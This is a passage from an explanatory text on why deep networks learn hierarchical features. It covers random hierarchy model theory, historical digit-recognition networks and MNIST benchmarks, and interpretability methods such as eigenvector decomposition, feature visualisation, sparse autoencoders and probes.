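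In convolutional networks trained on data with three levels, exchanging synonyms at the lowest level stopped mattering from the second layer on, at the middle level from the third, and at the top level from the fourth. This is direct evidence that the layers processed the data from local to global. However, the networks' windows matched the data's tree structure, which made it hard for the work to be divided among the layers in any other way. Sensitivity to exchanges at all levels fell at about the same training set size, as did the test error.

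Two further experiments show that depth alone doesn't produce this result. In the first, Cagnetta and colleagues studied deep networks in the "lazy" regime, where a network is so wide that training barely changes any single weight. Its hidden features stay essentially as they were at the random start, and training only finds a good way to combine them. Although these networks had the right structure for the data, their error stayed well above zero even when the training set contained nearly all possible inputs.

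In the second, they changed the rules so that every group of symbols occurred equally often with every class. The hierarchy was still there, but counting could no longer reveal it. Deep networks did hardly better than guessing, even when the training set contained more than 90% of all possible inputs. With two classes, two symbols and two versions of each feature, this altered task is parity.

### What has been proved

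Most of the evidence so far comes from experiments and approximate calculations. Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026) proved the half of the result that concerns deep networks in *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*. They showed that a convolutional network with L layers can learn the random hierarchy model from roughly m^L examples, ignoring smaller factors.

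The training procedure works on one layer at a time, starting at the input. Each layer learns to predict the final label from a single group of symbols. It can't do this well, but its output approaches the probability of each class given that group. These probabilities are the same for all synonyms and different for other groups, so the next layer can use them in place of the hidden feature, which it never receives. The hard part of the proof is showing that each layer's small errors don't grow as they pass to later layers.

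Ren and colleagues assume that no group is ambiguous and that the group size is known in advance. They also train the layers separately, whereas ordinary backpropagation trains them together. The claim that shallow networks need exponentially more examples on this model is still a conjecture.

Two other papers from 2026 prove related results. *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models* proves that residual networks, in which each layer adds its result to its input, can learn a broad class of hierarchies one layer at a time. But according to Ren and colleagues, the training procedure is given the correct intermediate results. For digits, this would require labels for strokes and loops, but MNIST labels only the digit.

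*Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks* (2026) covers a different task, learning deep quadratic functions, which apply quadratic formulas to the results of earlier ones. It proves both that networks whose depth grows slowly with the problem's size can learn these functions and that networks of any fixed depth can't even approximate some of them without becoming impractically wide.

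### Neural Low-Degree Filtering

The Random Hierarchy Model uses its own symbols and rules, so it doesn't show which features a network will learn from photographs or scans. Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering*, propose a simplified version of training that applies to any data. They derive it from gradient descent on a network whose weights start out very small and are smallest in the later layers. With these starting weights, each layer learns almost independently of the layers above it.

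Each layer does two things. First it selects features. Let z be the current representation of an example and y its label, +1 for one class and −1 for the other, with equally many of each. The method computes

C = average of y z zᵀ,

a grid in which the entry in row i and column j is the average of the label times the i-th number times the j-th number. From this grid it extracts the weighted sums of z whose squares are most strongly correlated with the label. It compares only sums whose weights have the same total size, which favours features that are simple in the current representation. It also keeps the single weighted sum that correlates best with the label directly.

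The second step takes random weighted sums of the selected features and applies a nonlinear function to them. This gives the next layer a new set of numbers to search, and the process repeats. At the end, the method fits an ordinary weighted sum to the last representation, and it doesn't use backpropagation at any stage.

XOR is a good test of the selection step. If the inputs are +1 or −1, and the label y is +1 when they agree and −1 when they differ, neither input is correlated with y. But x₁ + x₂ is 2 or −2 when the inputs agree and 0 when they differ, so its square determines the label, and the method finds this sum immediately. When the label is the parity of eight inputs, every entry of C is zero on average. The method then has nothing to select, because no weighted sum of the inputs has a square that is correlated with the label.

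Dandi and colleagues conclude that depth helps only if every intermediate step leaves a signal of this kind, a condition they call low-degree compositionality. A label that is a very complicated function of the pixels can still be easy to learn if a simple statistic of the pixels reveals the first useful features, a simple statistic of those features reveals the next ones, and so on.

The theory also predicts how many examples are needed to learn a feature. The feature's correlation with the label has to exceed the sampling noise, which is proportional to √(D/n), where n is the number of examples and D measures how many directions the layer still has to search. A feature with half the correlation therefore needs about four times as many examples.

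Dandi and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a public set of small colour photographs, using the task of telling animals from vehicles. They compared the features found with n examples to those found with 60,000, and each feature became recognisable when n was near the predicted number. With few examples, or early in training, the method was about as accurate as gradient descent or better, for both fully connected and convolutional networks. The filters in its first convolutional layer were edge-like, as they often are in trained networks.

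Gradient descent overtook the method with more data and more training, so the theory best describes an early stage of learning. When Dandi and colleagues trained all layers together instead of one by one, the layers no longer acquired their features in clearly separate stages. Backpropagation also allows later layers to correct earlier ones, and the method has no equivalent.

### Compositional targets with known formulas

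The same idea gives precise estimates when the inputs are random numbers and the label follows a known formula. Tabanelli, Dandi and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning of Compositional Targets with Hierarchical Spectral Methods*, use d inputs drawn from a normal distribution. The formula first computes d^ε hidden quantities, each quadratic in the inputs, and then takes a quadratic combination of them, so the label is a degree-four polynomial in the inputs.

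A method with fixed features, such as a lazy network, must treat this like any other polynomial of degree four, so it needs on the order of d⁴ examples. A method that finds the hidden quantities first should need about d^(2+ε), because each of the d^ε quantities has on the order of d² coefficients. With d = 100 inputs and ten hidden quantities (ε = ½), the second method should need about 100,000 examples instead of 100 million. In experiments with 80 to 140 inputs, the error dropped when the number of examples was near the predicted value.

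Tabanelli and colleagues' proof is incomplete. In the November 2026 version, the first and most demanding step, finding the hidden quantities, depends on a conjecture. The proved bounds also require ε to be below ⅓, so they don't cover the experiments at ε = ½.

Wortsman Zurich, Tabanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws from Sequential Feature Recovery*, give the hidden quantities different strengths. They prove that each quantity becomes detectable at a sharp threshold in the number of training examples. The threshold is inversely proportional to the square of the quantity's strength, so weaker quantities need more examples. When there are very many quantities, the separate thresholds blend together and the error falls smoothly as the training set grows. The thresholds rank the quantities by how many examples they need, and a network trained once on a fixed set needn't learn them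 in that order.

### Does handwriting fit such a tree?

Some evidence suggests that natural data have a hierarchy of this kind. In *The Physics of Data and Tasks*, Favero (2025) studied diffusion models, which generate images or text by removing noise step by step. His theory predicts an abrupt change at a certain point in this process for data built like the Random Hierarchy Model, and he found such a change with real images and text. This supports a layered structure in general, but it doesn't show that the layers for digits are strokes and loops.

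Cagnetta and colleagues also roughly estimated how many training examples CIFAR-10 requires. With ten classes, three levels and 5 to 15 versions of each feature, n_c m^L is between about 1,000 and 30,000, which is comparable to what modern networks need. But they chose the number of levels and versions because the values seemed reasonable, and other reasonable values would give very different estimates. With five levels instead of three, the upper end would be over 7 million.

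Handwriting violates several of the model's assumptions. The same curve of ink can be the bottom of a 3, a 5 or an 8, so a part doesn't determine what it belongs to, and some whole digits in MNIST are ambiguous too. Strokes also don't stay inside fixed blocks of pixels. A writer's slant or a thick pen changes every stroke of a digit at once, so one part of the image gives information about how the writer drew the rest, whereas in the model each choice of synonym is independent of the others.

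The largest difference is in whether inputs that are close together tend to share a label. In the Random Hierarchy Model, changing a single symbol can change the label, so an input's nearest neighbours are a poor guide to its class. Changing one pixel of a scanned digit almost never changes which digit it shows, and images that overlap closely usually show the same digit. Nearest-neighbour matching therefore does well on MNIST, even though the stored examples are a tiny fraction of all the ways to write a digit. MNIST is not the kind of data on which the theorems show shallow methods failing badly.

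## Experiments that built and compared digit-reading networks

Layered digit-reading networks are older than nearly all of these theorems. Their builders wanted programs that worked, but they often changed one part of a design and measured the error again, so their records also serve as experiments on what layers and small windows contribute.

### Features set by hand, and features learned

*Neocognitron* (Fukushima, 1980) described a network modelled on David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's theory of the visual cortex. In that theory, cells at later stages respond to more complicated shapes over a larger area, and their responses depend less on exact position. Fukushima's network has three stages, each with two layers. In the first layer of a stage, groups of cells detect features, and all the cells in a group apply the same weights at different places, as in a feature map. A cell in the second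 layer responds whenever at least one cell in a small neighbourhood of the corresponding first-layer group responds strongly, much like pooling.

The network learned its features without labels. For each image, the program picked the cells that responded most strongly in their neighbourhoods, strengthened the connections that had made them respond, and copied the change to the rest of the group. Fukushima presented the digits 0 to 4, 20 times each, in random positions. Afterwards, each digit activated only its own cell in the last layer, even when he shifted it, resized it or bent it a little. With all ten digits, the network worked only if he carefully chose the settings and how to present the digits. He suspected that 24 groups per layer were too few, but his computer lacked the memory for more. These tests used a handful of drawn patterns, so they don't measure how often the network would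 misread strangers' handwriting.

Fukushima also sketched how such a network might recognise an A. It would first find the peak at the top and the two junctions where the bar meets the sides, then check their arrangement. This is an early version of the idea that a network detects strokes and then combines them into shapes. He warned that this was only an example and that a trained network need not form exactly these features.

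In 1988 John Denker and colleagues at Bell Labs built a reader for postal-code digits. Their program straightened each digit, thinned its strokes and applied 18 small windows. The designers set the weights of these first layers by hand, so they already knew what features the layers detected. Only the fully connected network that followed learned from examples. A year later, Le Cun and colleagues at the same laboratory used backpropagation to set all the weights, so researchers had to find out what the early layers responded to.

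### The postal-code network, layer by layer

The network takes a digit scaled to 16 by 16 pixels and placed in a blank 28 by 28 frame. The wide margin keeps the convolution windows from running off the edge. Two convolutional layers alternate with two layers that average 2 by 2 blocks, followed by ten output units.

| Layer | Output | Receptive field (pixels) | Free parameters | Connections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
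| Convolution | 4 maps of 24 by 24 | 5 by 5 | 104 | 59,904 |
| Averaging | 4 maps of 12 by 12 | 6 by 6 | 8 | 2,880 |
| Convolution | 12 maps of 8 by 8 | 14 by 14 | 512 | 32,768 |
| Averaging | 12 maps of 4 by 4 | 16 by 16 | 24 | 960 |
| Output | 10 units | whole frame | 1,930 | 1,930 |
| Total | | | 2,578 | 98,442 |

Each unit in the last hidden layer has a receptive field 16 pixels wide, the same width as the digit. After the first averaging, each unit covers six pixels and neighbouring units are two pixels apart in the image, so a row of five covers 6 + 4 × 2 = 14 pixels. Units in the next maps are also two pixels apart, so averaging two neighbours adds another two pixels. If the digit is in the middle of the frame, though, even the best-placed unit misses two columns and two rows of the digit, and only the output units combine information from all of it.

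The network has few free parameters because many connections share one weight. Each of the four maps in the first layer has 25 weights and a bias, which makes 104 parameters for the layer's 2,304 units. Each unit has 26 connections, counting the bias. A fully connected layer with as many units would need 1.8 million parameters. Each averaging map has one weight, shared by all its inputs, and one bias. In the second convolutional layer, four maps take their input from one earlier map and eight take it from two, so the layer has 20 sets of 25 weights and 12 biases, or 512 parameters. The output layer doesn't share weights. Each of its ten units has a bias and a separate weight for each of the 192 numbers in the last hidden layer, so this layer contains three quarters of the network's parameters.

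The same group published a different network that year, and the two are easy to confuse. *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition* (LeCun, Boser and colleagues, 1989) described a network with 9,760 free parameters, no averaging layers, and a fully connected hidden layer of 30 units. It got 5.0% of the handwritten test digits wrong. Le Cun and colleagues started from this design and cut its parameters to about a quarter using the method of *Optimal Brain Damage*. The method deletes the less important weights of a working network, often half of them or more, without making it less accurate.

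### How well it read, and what it got wrong

Le Cun and colleagues trained the smaller network on 7,291 handwritten digits and 2,549 printed ones. The test set had 2,007 handwritten digits and 700 printed ones, in fonts absent from the training set. After 30 passes through the training data, which took about three days on a workstation of the time, the network got 3.4% of the test set wrong, or about 92 digits. All of these were handwritten, so the error rate on handwriting alone was about 4.6%.

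In mail sorting, a wrong answer may be worse than no answer, so Le Cun and colleagues also let the program reject doubtful digits. It accepted a digit only if the highest score was high enough, the second-highest was low enough, and the gap between them was large enough. To bring the error down to 1%, it had to reject 5.7% of the whole test set, or 9% of the handwritten digits. They tuned the three thresholds on the test set, so results on new digits would probably be a little worse.

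Half of the 92 errors came from faulty segmentation and another quarter from wrong labels. Some of the remaining digits were ambiguous to people too. Only a few errors had no cause that the network's makers could find. An error rate like this partly reflects the data, and a better network could have removed only some of the errors.

### Shared weights against full connection

LeCun and colleagues argued that a network with fewer free parameters is more likely to do well on new digits, provided it can still compute what the task needs. LeCun had tested this in 1989 with 120 digits drawn with a mouse, each placed in four horizontal positions to make 480 images. He trained five networks on 320 of the images, and all five learned them perfectly. On the other 160, a network without hidden layers got 80.0% right, and one with 12 fully connected hidden units got 87.0%. A network with two hidden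 layers, in which each hidden unit was connected to a small window of the layer below and had its own weights, reached 88.5%. Sharing weights within the first hidden layer raised this to 94.0%, and sharing them in both layers raised it to 98.4%.

The last three networks had almost the same number of free parameters (1,226, 1,132 and 1,060), so the parameter count hardly explains the jump from 88.5% to 98.4%. The networks with shared weights had more feature maps, which may also have helped. They also had an advantage in the test, because the random split made nearly every test image a sideways-shifted copy of some training image, and shared weights are designed to handle shifts.

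Martin and Pittman, in *Recognizing Hand-Printed Letters and Digits*, got a much less impressive result with realistic data. They had 40,000 digits from bank cheques, scaled to the same size, and set aside 4,000 for testing. They compared a fully connected network with 62,210 free parameters, one with small windows but separate weights (77,250), and one with small windows and shared weights (4,857). Small windows and shared weights helped only slightly, mainly when the training set was small. Changing the number of hidden units made almost no difference. A theoretical rule of the time implied that their largest networks would need roughly a million examples to get the error below 10%, but about 5,000 were enough. Martin and Pittman advised developers to concentrate on collecting data.

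The comparison may have shown little difference between the designs partly because they were all close to the limit of the data. A person who read the same test digits got 3.4% wrong, because the program that cut the digits out of the cheques had damaged some of them, and the best network got 4% wrong. The two experiments are compatible if shared weights mostly make up for a lack of training examples. That would explain why they helped a great deal with 320 images of shifted digits but much less with 35,000 images of digits already scaled to size.

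### Depth, distortion and slant on MNIST

MNIST is cleaner than the other two datasets and leaves more room for methods to differ. In *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (1998), LeCun, Bottou and colleagues used it to compare their convolutional networks, called LeNets, with fully connected networks and many other methods. LeNet-1 is the small 1989 network, retrained on MNIST digits. The fully connected networks are identified below by their layer sizes.

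| Network | Free parameters | Test error | Test error with distorted copies in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 784-300-10 | 238,510 | 4.7% | 3.6% |
| 784-1000-10 | 795,010 | 4.5% | 3.8% |
| 784-300-100-10 | 266,610 | 3.05% | 2.50% |
| 784-1000-150-10 | 936,660 | 2.95% | 2.45% |
| LeNet-1 | about 2,600 | 1.7% | not given |
| LeNet-4 | about 17,000 | 1.1% | not given |
| LeNet-5 | 60,000 | 0.95% | 0.8% |

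Comparing the fully connected networks gives a fairly clean test of how depth affects error. Adding a second hidden layer of 100 units to the 300-unit network increases its parameters by 12% and cuts the error by about a third. Widening the single hidden layer to 1,000 units more than triples the parameters but barely reduces the error. The quoted error rates are uncertain by about 0.1 percentage points, which is too little to explain the improvement from the second layer but could explain the improvement from widening.

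The LeNets do better still, with far fewer parameters than the fully connected networks. Having fewer parameters can't be the whole reason, because the largest LeNet performs best. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of small windows either, because a LeNet also has shared weights, averaging and more layers.

LeNet-5 takes a frame of 32 by 32 pixels, so that the end of a stroke near the edge of the digit can still fall in the middle of a late unit's receptive field. It first has six maps of 28 by 28, which are averaged down to 14 by 14. Next are sixteen maps of 10 by 10, which are averaged down to 5 by 5. Most of these sixteen take input from only three or four of the first six, because LeCun and colleagues hoped that maps with different inputs would learn different features. The sixteen maps are followed by 120 units, each with the whole frame as its receptive field, then a layer of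 84 units and the ten outputs.

The designers chose by hand what the 84 units should represent. For each digit they drew a stylised picture of 7 by 12 pixels, one pixel per unit, and training pushed the units towards the picture of the correct digit. The network's answer is the digit whose picture is closest. If someone inspected this layer and found digit shapes, the shapes would be there because the designers chose them.

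Adding distorted copies of the training images also reduces the error. LeCun and colleagues added 540,000 randomly shifted, stretched, squeezed and slanted copies to the 60,000 originals and kept the length of training the same. The error of LeNet-5 fell from 0.95% to 0.8%, although the network was trained on each image only about twice.

In the same paper, a few lines of hand-written geometry provided much of the accuracy gain that extra layers did. Straightening slanted digits first, as described earlier for nearest-neighbour matching, cut the error of the 300-unit network with one hidden layer from 4.7% to 1.6%. This was a bigger improvement than adding a second hidden layer gave, and it brought the network level with LeNet-1 on ordinary digits. The straightened images were also cropped to 20 by 20 pixels, which may have contributed.

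Later results on the MNIST database's page further weaken the case for convolution, at least for digits. A network with one hidden layer of 800 units, trained with a better cost function, got 1.6% of digits wrong without any straightening. The same kind of network got 0.7% wrong when trained with elastic distortions, which bend each training digit at random. A large fully connected network with five hidden layers, also trained on distorted digits, got 0.35% wrong. The networks trained on distorted digits learned to tolerate small shifts and bends by seeing many altered examples, whereas a convolutional network gets part of that tolerance from its design.

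### The same pixels in a different order

One experiment changes only which pixels are next to each other. The program picks one random order for the 784 pixels and rearranges every training and test image in that order. This loses no information, because anyone who knows the order can reverse it.

LeCun and colleagues point out that a fully connected network does just as well on the shuffled digits. Suppose the shuffle moves pixel 407 to position 12. If position 12 gets the weights that pixel 407 had, and the weights for all the other pixels move in the same way, the network computes the same sums as before. Training is no harder, because the starting weights are random and no position is special.

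The shuffle removes the spatial pattern that a convolutional network's design depends on. Each 5 by 5 window now covers 25 pixels from all over the digit. For a pixel in the middle of a window, the chance that its old right-hand neighbour is also in that window is 24 in 783, or about 3%. An edge no longer appears as a row of dark pixels next to a row of light ones. Sharing weights now does harm because it applies the same 25 weights to unrelated groups of pixels, and averaging blends unrelated values. The network still has the same layers and number of parameters but loses its advantage over a fully connected one, which suggests that the advantage came from the match between the windows and the layout of real images.

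The advantage is limited on MNIST, however, since the table model TabPFN got only 1.4% wrong without any information about neighbours.

### The 1989 work with modern training

In 2022 the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy rebuilt the larger of the two 1989 networks, which had 9,760 parameters, to find out how much of the progress since then came from better training. The original postal digits seem to be lost, so he shrank MNIST digits to 16 by 16 pixels and used the same numbers of training and test images. Training took 90 seconds on a laptop instead of three days. His copy got 82 of the 2,007 test digits wrong, against 102 in 1989. Because the digits were different, the 20-error difference is weak evidence about how the two programs compare.

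He then kept the network's layout and size and changed how he trained it:

| Change, added to those above it | Test digits wrong |
|---|---|
| 1989 method | 82 |
| Cost function now standard for choosing among classes | 87 |
| Gradient descent with a separate step size for each parameter | 72 |
| Training digits shifted by up to one pixel, with more passes | 43 |
| ReLU, and random silencing of some units during training (dropout) | 32 |

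A difference of five errors could easily be due to chance, but the total drop of about 60% is too large for that. The biggest single improvement came from shifting the training digits by one pixel. Karpathy checked that neither extra training passes nor ReLU achieved much alone. More data also helped. With 50,000 training digits, the 1989 method got 54 wrong and the modern one got 24 wrong.

When two networks have the same layout, one can still make more than twice as many errors as the other. That difference is about as large as the gap between a fully connected network and a LeNet in 1998, so a comparison of architectures means little unless both networks are trained equally well.

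### The last few errors

After training with distorted digits, LeNet-5 misread 82 of the 10,000 MNIST test images. LeCun and colleagues printed all 82. Some are ambiguous, but people can easily read several others, written in styles that were rare in the training set. The group reduced the error rate to 0.7% by combining three LeNet-4s, two of them trained mainly on digits that were difficult for the others.

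In 2020 Sanghyeon An and colleagues combined the votes of many convolutional networks with windows of different sizes and reached a best error rate of 0.09%, or nine wrong images. This is among the lowest error rates published for MNIST. A year later Curtis Northcutt and colleagues had people check suspicious labels in the test set, and they judged 15 to be wrong. A program that read every digit correctly would disagree with those 15 labels and have an error rate of 0.15%. A program with only nine errors must agree with at least six of the rejected labels. Perhaps those digits are ambiguous, or perhaps the long reuse of the test set has favoured programs that repeat its mistakes. Either way, differences of a few hundredths of a percentage point on MNIST no longer measure how well a program reads.

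Even a real difference in error shows only that one design reads digits better than another. In these experiments, depth helped fully connected networks, and small windows with shared weights helped most when examples were few, but the error rates don't show whether a hidden unit responded to a stroke, a loop or something without a name. In LeCun and colleagues' comparison, for example, one version of a support vector machine, which has no learned layers, got 0.8% of the MNIST test images wrong, the same as LeNet-5 with distorted training digits. The support vector machine multiplies a new image pixel by pixel with selected training images, adds up each set of products, raises the totals to a fixed power and combines the results in a weighted sum. Its features are fixed products of pixel values, taken from anywhere in the image.

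## What the layers of trained networks contain

Researchers have to examine a trained network to find out what its hidden units respond to, most simply by plotting a unit's weights as an image. For a unit in the first hidden layer of a fully connected MNIST network, a program can lay out the 784 weights in a 28 by 28 grid, with positive weights in blue and negative ones in red. An edge detector like the one described earlier would show up as a short blue bar between two red ones.

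### A digit reader without edge detectors

3Blue1Brown plotted the weights of the 784-16-16-10 network after training, when it classified about 96% of new digits correctly. The plots look almost random, apart from some loose blobs, and don't show the short, clean edges that 3Blue1Brown had hoped to find. Wider networks may differ, because 16 units are too few for edge detection. The box that holds an MNIST digit fits sixteen separate 5-by-5-pixel patches, so even one detector per patch for each of four edge directions would take 64 units.

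When the input is random noise, the network gives 5 a high score and the other digits low ones, just as it does for a real 5. It computes ten scores for any list of 784 numbers, but training corrects those scores only for images of digits. Every training image had one right answer, so the cost function never favoured similar scores for all ten digits. A network can therefore read digits well without containing anything like a description of how to draw them.

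Another small fully connected network, this one with ReLU units, distinguishes a 7 from a 1 using a side effect of centring MNIST digits on their centre of mass. Two of its hidden units lower the score for 1 when there is ink close to the bottom edge of the frame. A plain vertical 1 that is 20 pixels tall has equal ink above and below its midpoint, so centring leaves four blank rows beneath it. A 7 has extra ink at the top, so its centre of mass is higher. If the bar adds ten pixels to a stem of 20, centring moves the digit down by about three rows and leaves only one blank row beneath it.

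Most hidden units in that network work by ruling digits out. For example, one unit counts against a 3 when there is ink on the far right of the image. The tail of a 2 can reach that area, but a 3 can't, because most of its ink is on its right side and centring the digit by its centre of mass moves it to the left. This way of ruling out a 3 would stop working if the dataset's makers had instead centred the smallest box around each digit. These readings come from an informal inspection of a single network. If they are right, the network can read many digits without detecting whether a line is straight or curved, or how the strokes join.

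### Strokes in the weights of a bilinear layer

With ReLU units, it is hard to work out from the weights alone how hidden units combine into a score, because a unit contributes nothing whenever its total is below zero. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-based Mechanistic Interpretability*, avoid the problem with a bilinear layer. Each of its units multiplies two weighted sums of the inputs, (r·x)(s·x), and applies no other nonlinear function. The score for a digit is then a weighted sum of these products:

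score = p₁(r₁·x)(s₁·x) + p₂(r₂·x)(s₂·x) + …

Multiplying out the brackets leaves only products of two inputs, so one can also write

score = sum of qᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ over all i and j = xᵀQx.

The grid Q depends only on the weights. Since xᵢxⱼ and xⱼxᵢ are equal, replacing both qᵢⱼ and qⱼᵢ with their average doesn't change the score, and it makes Q symmetric. A standard theorem of linear algebra says that a symmetric grid splits into lists of numbers v₁, v₂ and so on, all at right angles to one another, each with a strength λ. The lists are the eigenvectors of Q and the strengths are its eigenvalues. In these terms,

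score = λ₁(v₁·x)² + λ₂(v₂·x)² + …

For example, a score equal to x₁x₂ becomes ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)². The eigenvector along (1, 1) has a positive eigenvalue, and the one along (1, −1) has a negative eigenvalue. The new formula gives exactly the same scores as the original layer.

In Pearce and colleagues' MNIST networks, a linear step comes before the bilinear layer, so a program can translate each eigenvector back into pixel weights and plot them. Each eigenvector's term depends on the square of the image's overlap with these weights, so the term is large when the image overlaps strongly with either the blue or the red areas of the plot. If the image overlaps equally with both, the two contributions cancel out.

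For the digit 5, the two eigenvectors with the largest positive eigenvalues match the horizontal stroke at the top, each at a slightly different position. The next two match the bottom part of the digit. Matching an eigenvector with a negative eigenvalue lowers the digit's score. One of these for 5 is an upward curve in the top right, where a 5 should have its horizontal stroke, and the strongest one for 4 marks ink that would turn the 4 into a 9. One badly drawn 5 had about equally large positive terms for 5, 6 and 8, and the network read it correctly because the negative terms lowered the score for 5 the least.

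Only a few of the hundreds of eigenvectors for each digit have large eigenvalues. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg showed in *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024), an earlier paper on the method, that keeping only ten per digit reduces accuracy by less than 1%. They also found that the top eigenvectors are similar when training starts from different random weights, with cosine similarities between 0.8 and 0.9. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

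How readable the plots are depends on training. When networks were trained without added noise or a penalty on large weights, the eigenvectors had large values at scattered pixels near the edge of the frame, where few training digits have any ink. Adding random noise to the training images removed these values and made the eigenvectors look more like digits. In the earlier experiments, adding noise to the input of every layer raised accuracy from 98.05% to 98.34%. Adding the weight penalty too made the plots even cleaner but brought accuracy back to its original level. Two networks can therefore be equally accurate even though one has much more readable weights.

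The same layer contains eigenvectors for parts of digits and others for whole digits, such as one that matches an entire 6, so the strokes aren't evidence of a local-to-global order. Pearce and colleagues also decomposed a network with two bilinear layers, which could have held strokes in one layer and shapes in the next. For a 6, they found sharp lines specific to that digit, which raise its score, and vague 6-like shapes, which lower it. They suspect that the vague shapes penalise anything that resembles a 6, and that only a real 6 has the exact lines to offset the penalty. The method can't handle networks with many layers, because the number of eigenvectors to examine grows exponentially with depth.

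### Images that excite a unit

A later unit's weights apply to the outputs of other units instead of pixels, so plotting them doesn't produce a picture of anything. Researchers can instead look for images that make the unit respond strongly. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, did this for an eight-layer network trained on 1.3 million photographs from the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. To see which part of a photograph had activated a unit, they set all other outputs in its layer to zero and ran the network backwards to the pixels, using the same weights. Where the network had pooled a block, the reverse pass put the value back where the maximum had been. The result resembles a small piece of the photograph and shows mainly the details that activated the unit.

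Zeiler and Fergus made nine of these pictures for each feature map they examined. Maps in the second layer responded to corners and to edges combined with colours, and maps in the third to textures such as mesh. In the fourth layer they found dog faces and birds' legs, and in the fifth whole objects, such as keyboards, in many positions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of this field, places the work at the start of modern efforts to look inside networks. The findings closely fit the usual account, but one map in the fifth layer responded to the grass behind the objects. The nine photographs seemed to have little in common, so they would not have suggested this on their own.

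In feature visualisation, a program synthesises an image by starting with noise and changing the pixels in small steps, each chosen to increase one unit's output. A unit that responds to photographs of dogs may be responding to fur or to grass, but everything in a synthesised image is there because it raised the unit's output. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) combined this method with photographs, drawn test shapes and weight plots to study InceptionV1, a convolutional network for photographs. They found a family of units in an early layer that respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, with each unit responding to curves that face a different direction.

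The weights show that each of these curve detectors takes its input mainly from simpler curve and line detectors in earlier layers, and that its positive weights are laid out along a curve. *Zoom In* describes similar steps later in the network, where eyes, snout, fur and tongue combine into a dog's head, and wheels and windows into a car. *Curve Circuits* (2021) reports that curve detectors with weights set by hand to the same design responded much like the trained ones.

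This is the best evidence that any network builds large features out of small ones, because it includes the connections as well as the features. But the work took thousands of hours, and by 2020 the group understood only about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 units well. Coverage was highest in the early layers, at about 80%. More units remained unexplained in the later layers, which contain the objects and object parts that complete the hierarchy.

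### Units with several meanings

Some units, called polysemantic, respond to several unrelated things. One in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues checked whether these share some subtle property, but synthesised images showed whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate things. Polysemantic units make connections hard to interpret, because a link between two units with five meanings each could represent any of 25 relations.

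It isn't obvious why training would produce polysemantic units, which respond to several unrelated things. Theodosis's lecture notes *What do deep networks learn and when do they learn it* explain that one might expect units to specialise, because a mixture of two edge detectors with different directions hardly detects edges at all. The usual explanation for polysemantic units is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has units by spreading each feature over several of them. Suppose two units have to represent three features that rarely occur together. A cat face could produce the outputs (1, 0), a car front (0, 1) and a keyboard (0.7, 0.7). Each unit then responds to two unrelated things, yet the pair of outputs still shows which of the three is present.

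A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that tries to undo this. It turns a layer's representation h into a much longer list z, then rebuilds h from z as a weighted sum. Its training minimises

|h − ĥ|² + c(z₁ + z₂ + …),

where ĥ is the rebuilt version, the entries of z can't be negative, and c sets the price of using them. In the example, z could have an entry each for cat faces, car fronts and keyboards. It could also rebuild (0.7, 0.7) from 0.7 of a cat face and 0.7 of a car front, but those entries add up to 1.4, whereas a single keyboard entry costs only 1. The penalty thus favours explaining each image with few features.

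Barez and colleagues list known weaknesses of the method: entries that never become active, duplicates of the same feature, and features that change when training starts from different random numbers. *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* (Järve, Khajuria and colleagues, 2026) treats the entries only as candidate features, because an entry may be a fragment of a feature or a mixture of several. Bilinear layers have a similar difficulty because the squared term (v·x)² allows the blue and red areas of one eigenvector to stand for different things. In one eigenvector for the digit 1, they match strokes with different slants.

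### Probes

A probe is a small classifier, usually a weighted sum, that researchers train on the output of one layer without changing the network. If the probe can predict a property of the image, that property is easy to extract from the layer. Alain and Bengio (2016) point out in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* that a layer can't contain more information about the label than the original pixels, but it can put that information into a form that a weighted sum can use.

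Alain and Bengio placed probes throughout a convolutional network for MNIST, starting before any training. Even with random weights, the probes' error fell from 8% to 2% through the network, with the largest drop at the first ReLU. After training, the error fell at nearly every step through the network. The untrained case shows that a probe can succeed on a layer that has learned nothing.

Alain and Bengio also tested ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 50 layers, on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. The probes' error was 94% after the first block of layers, 77% about halfway through and 31% at the end. The early figures are probably too high. To save memory, each probe received only the average of every feature map, which removes all information about position, and the early layers also had far fewer maps. Even so, the steady fall supports the idea that classes become easier to separate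 with depth. It doesn't show that the features progress from edges to objects. Testing that would require probes for edges and other properties besides the label.

### Transformers that can combine distant patches at once

Convolutional networks progress from local to global features partly because their early units have small receptive fields. Vision transformers don't have this restriction. They cut an image into patches, usually 16 by 16 pixels, and represent each patch as a list of numbers. In every layer, several components called attention heads update each list by adding a weighted average of information from all the patches, with weights that depend on what the patches contain. A patch in one corner can therefore use information from the opposite corner in the first layer.

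*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), which introduced the vision transformer, measured the distance over which each attention head gathered information. In the lowest layers, some heads covered most of the image and others only a small neighbourhood, and the distance increased with depth. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2021) found the same mixture. It also found that the more widely a head gathered information, the less its output resembled that of a ResNet's early layers.

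*An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* (2024) trained a transformer on single pixels instead of patches. This transformer's early layers relied more on small groups of neighboring pixels than the early layers of a comparable patch-based transformer, so training can produce locality that the design doesn't require. But attention in these early layers also picked out foreground objects, which is usually thought to happen in much later layers.

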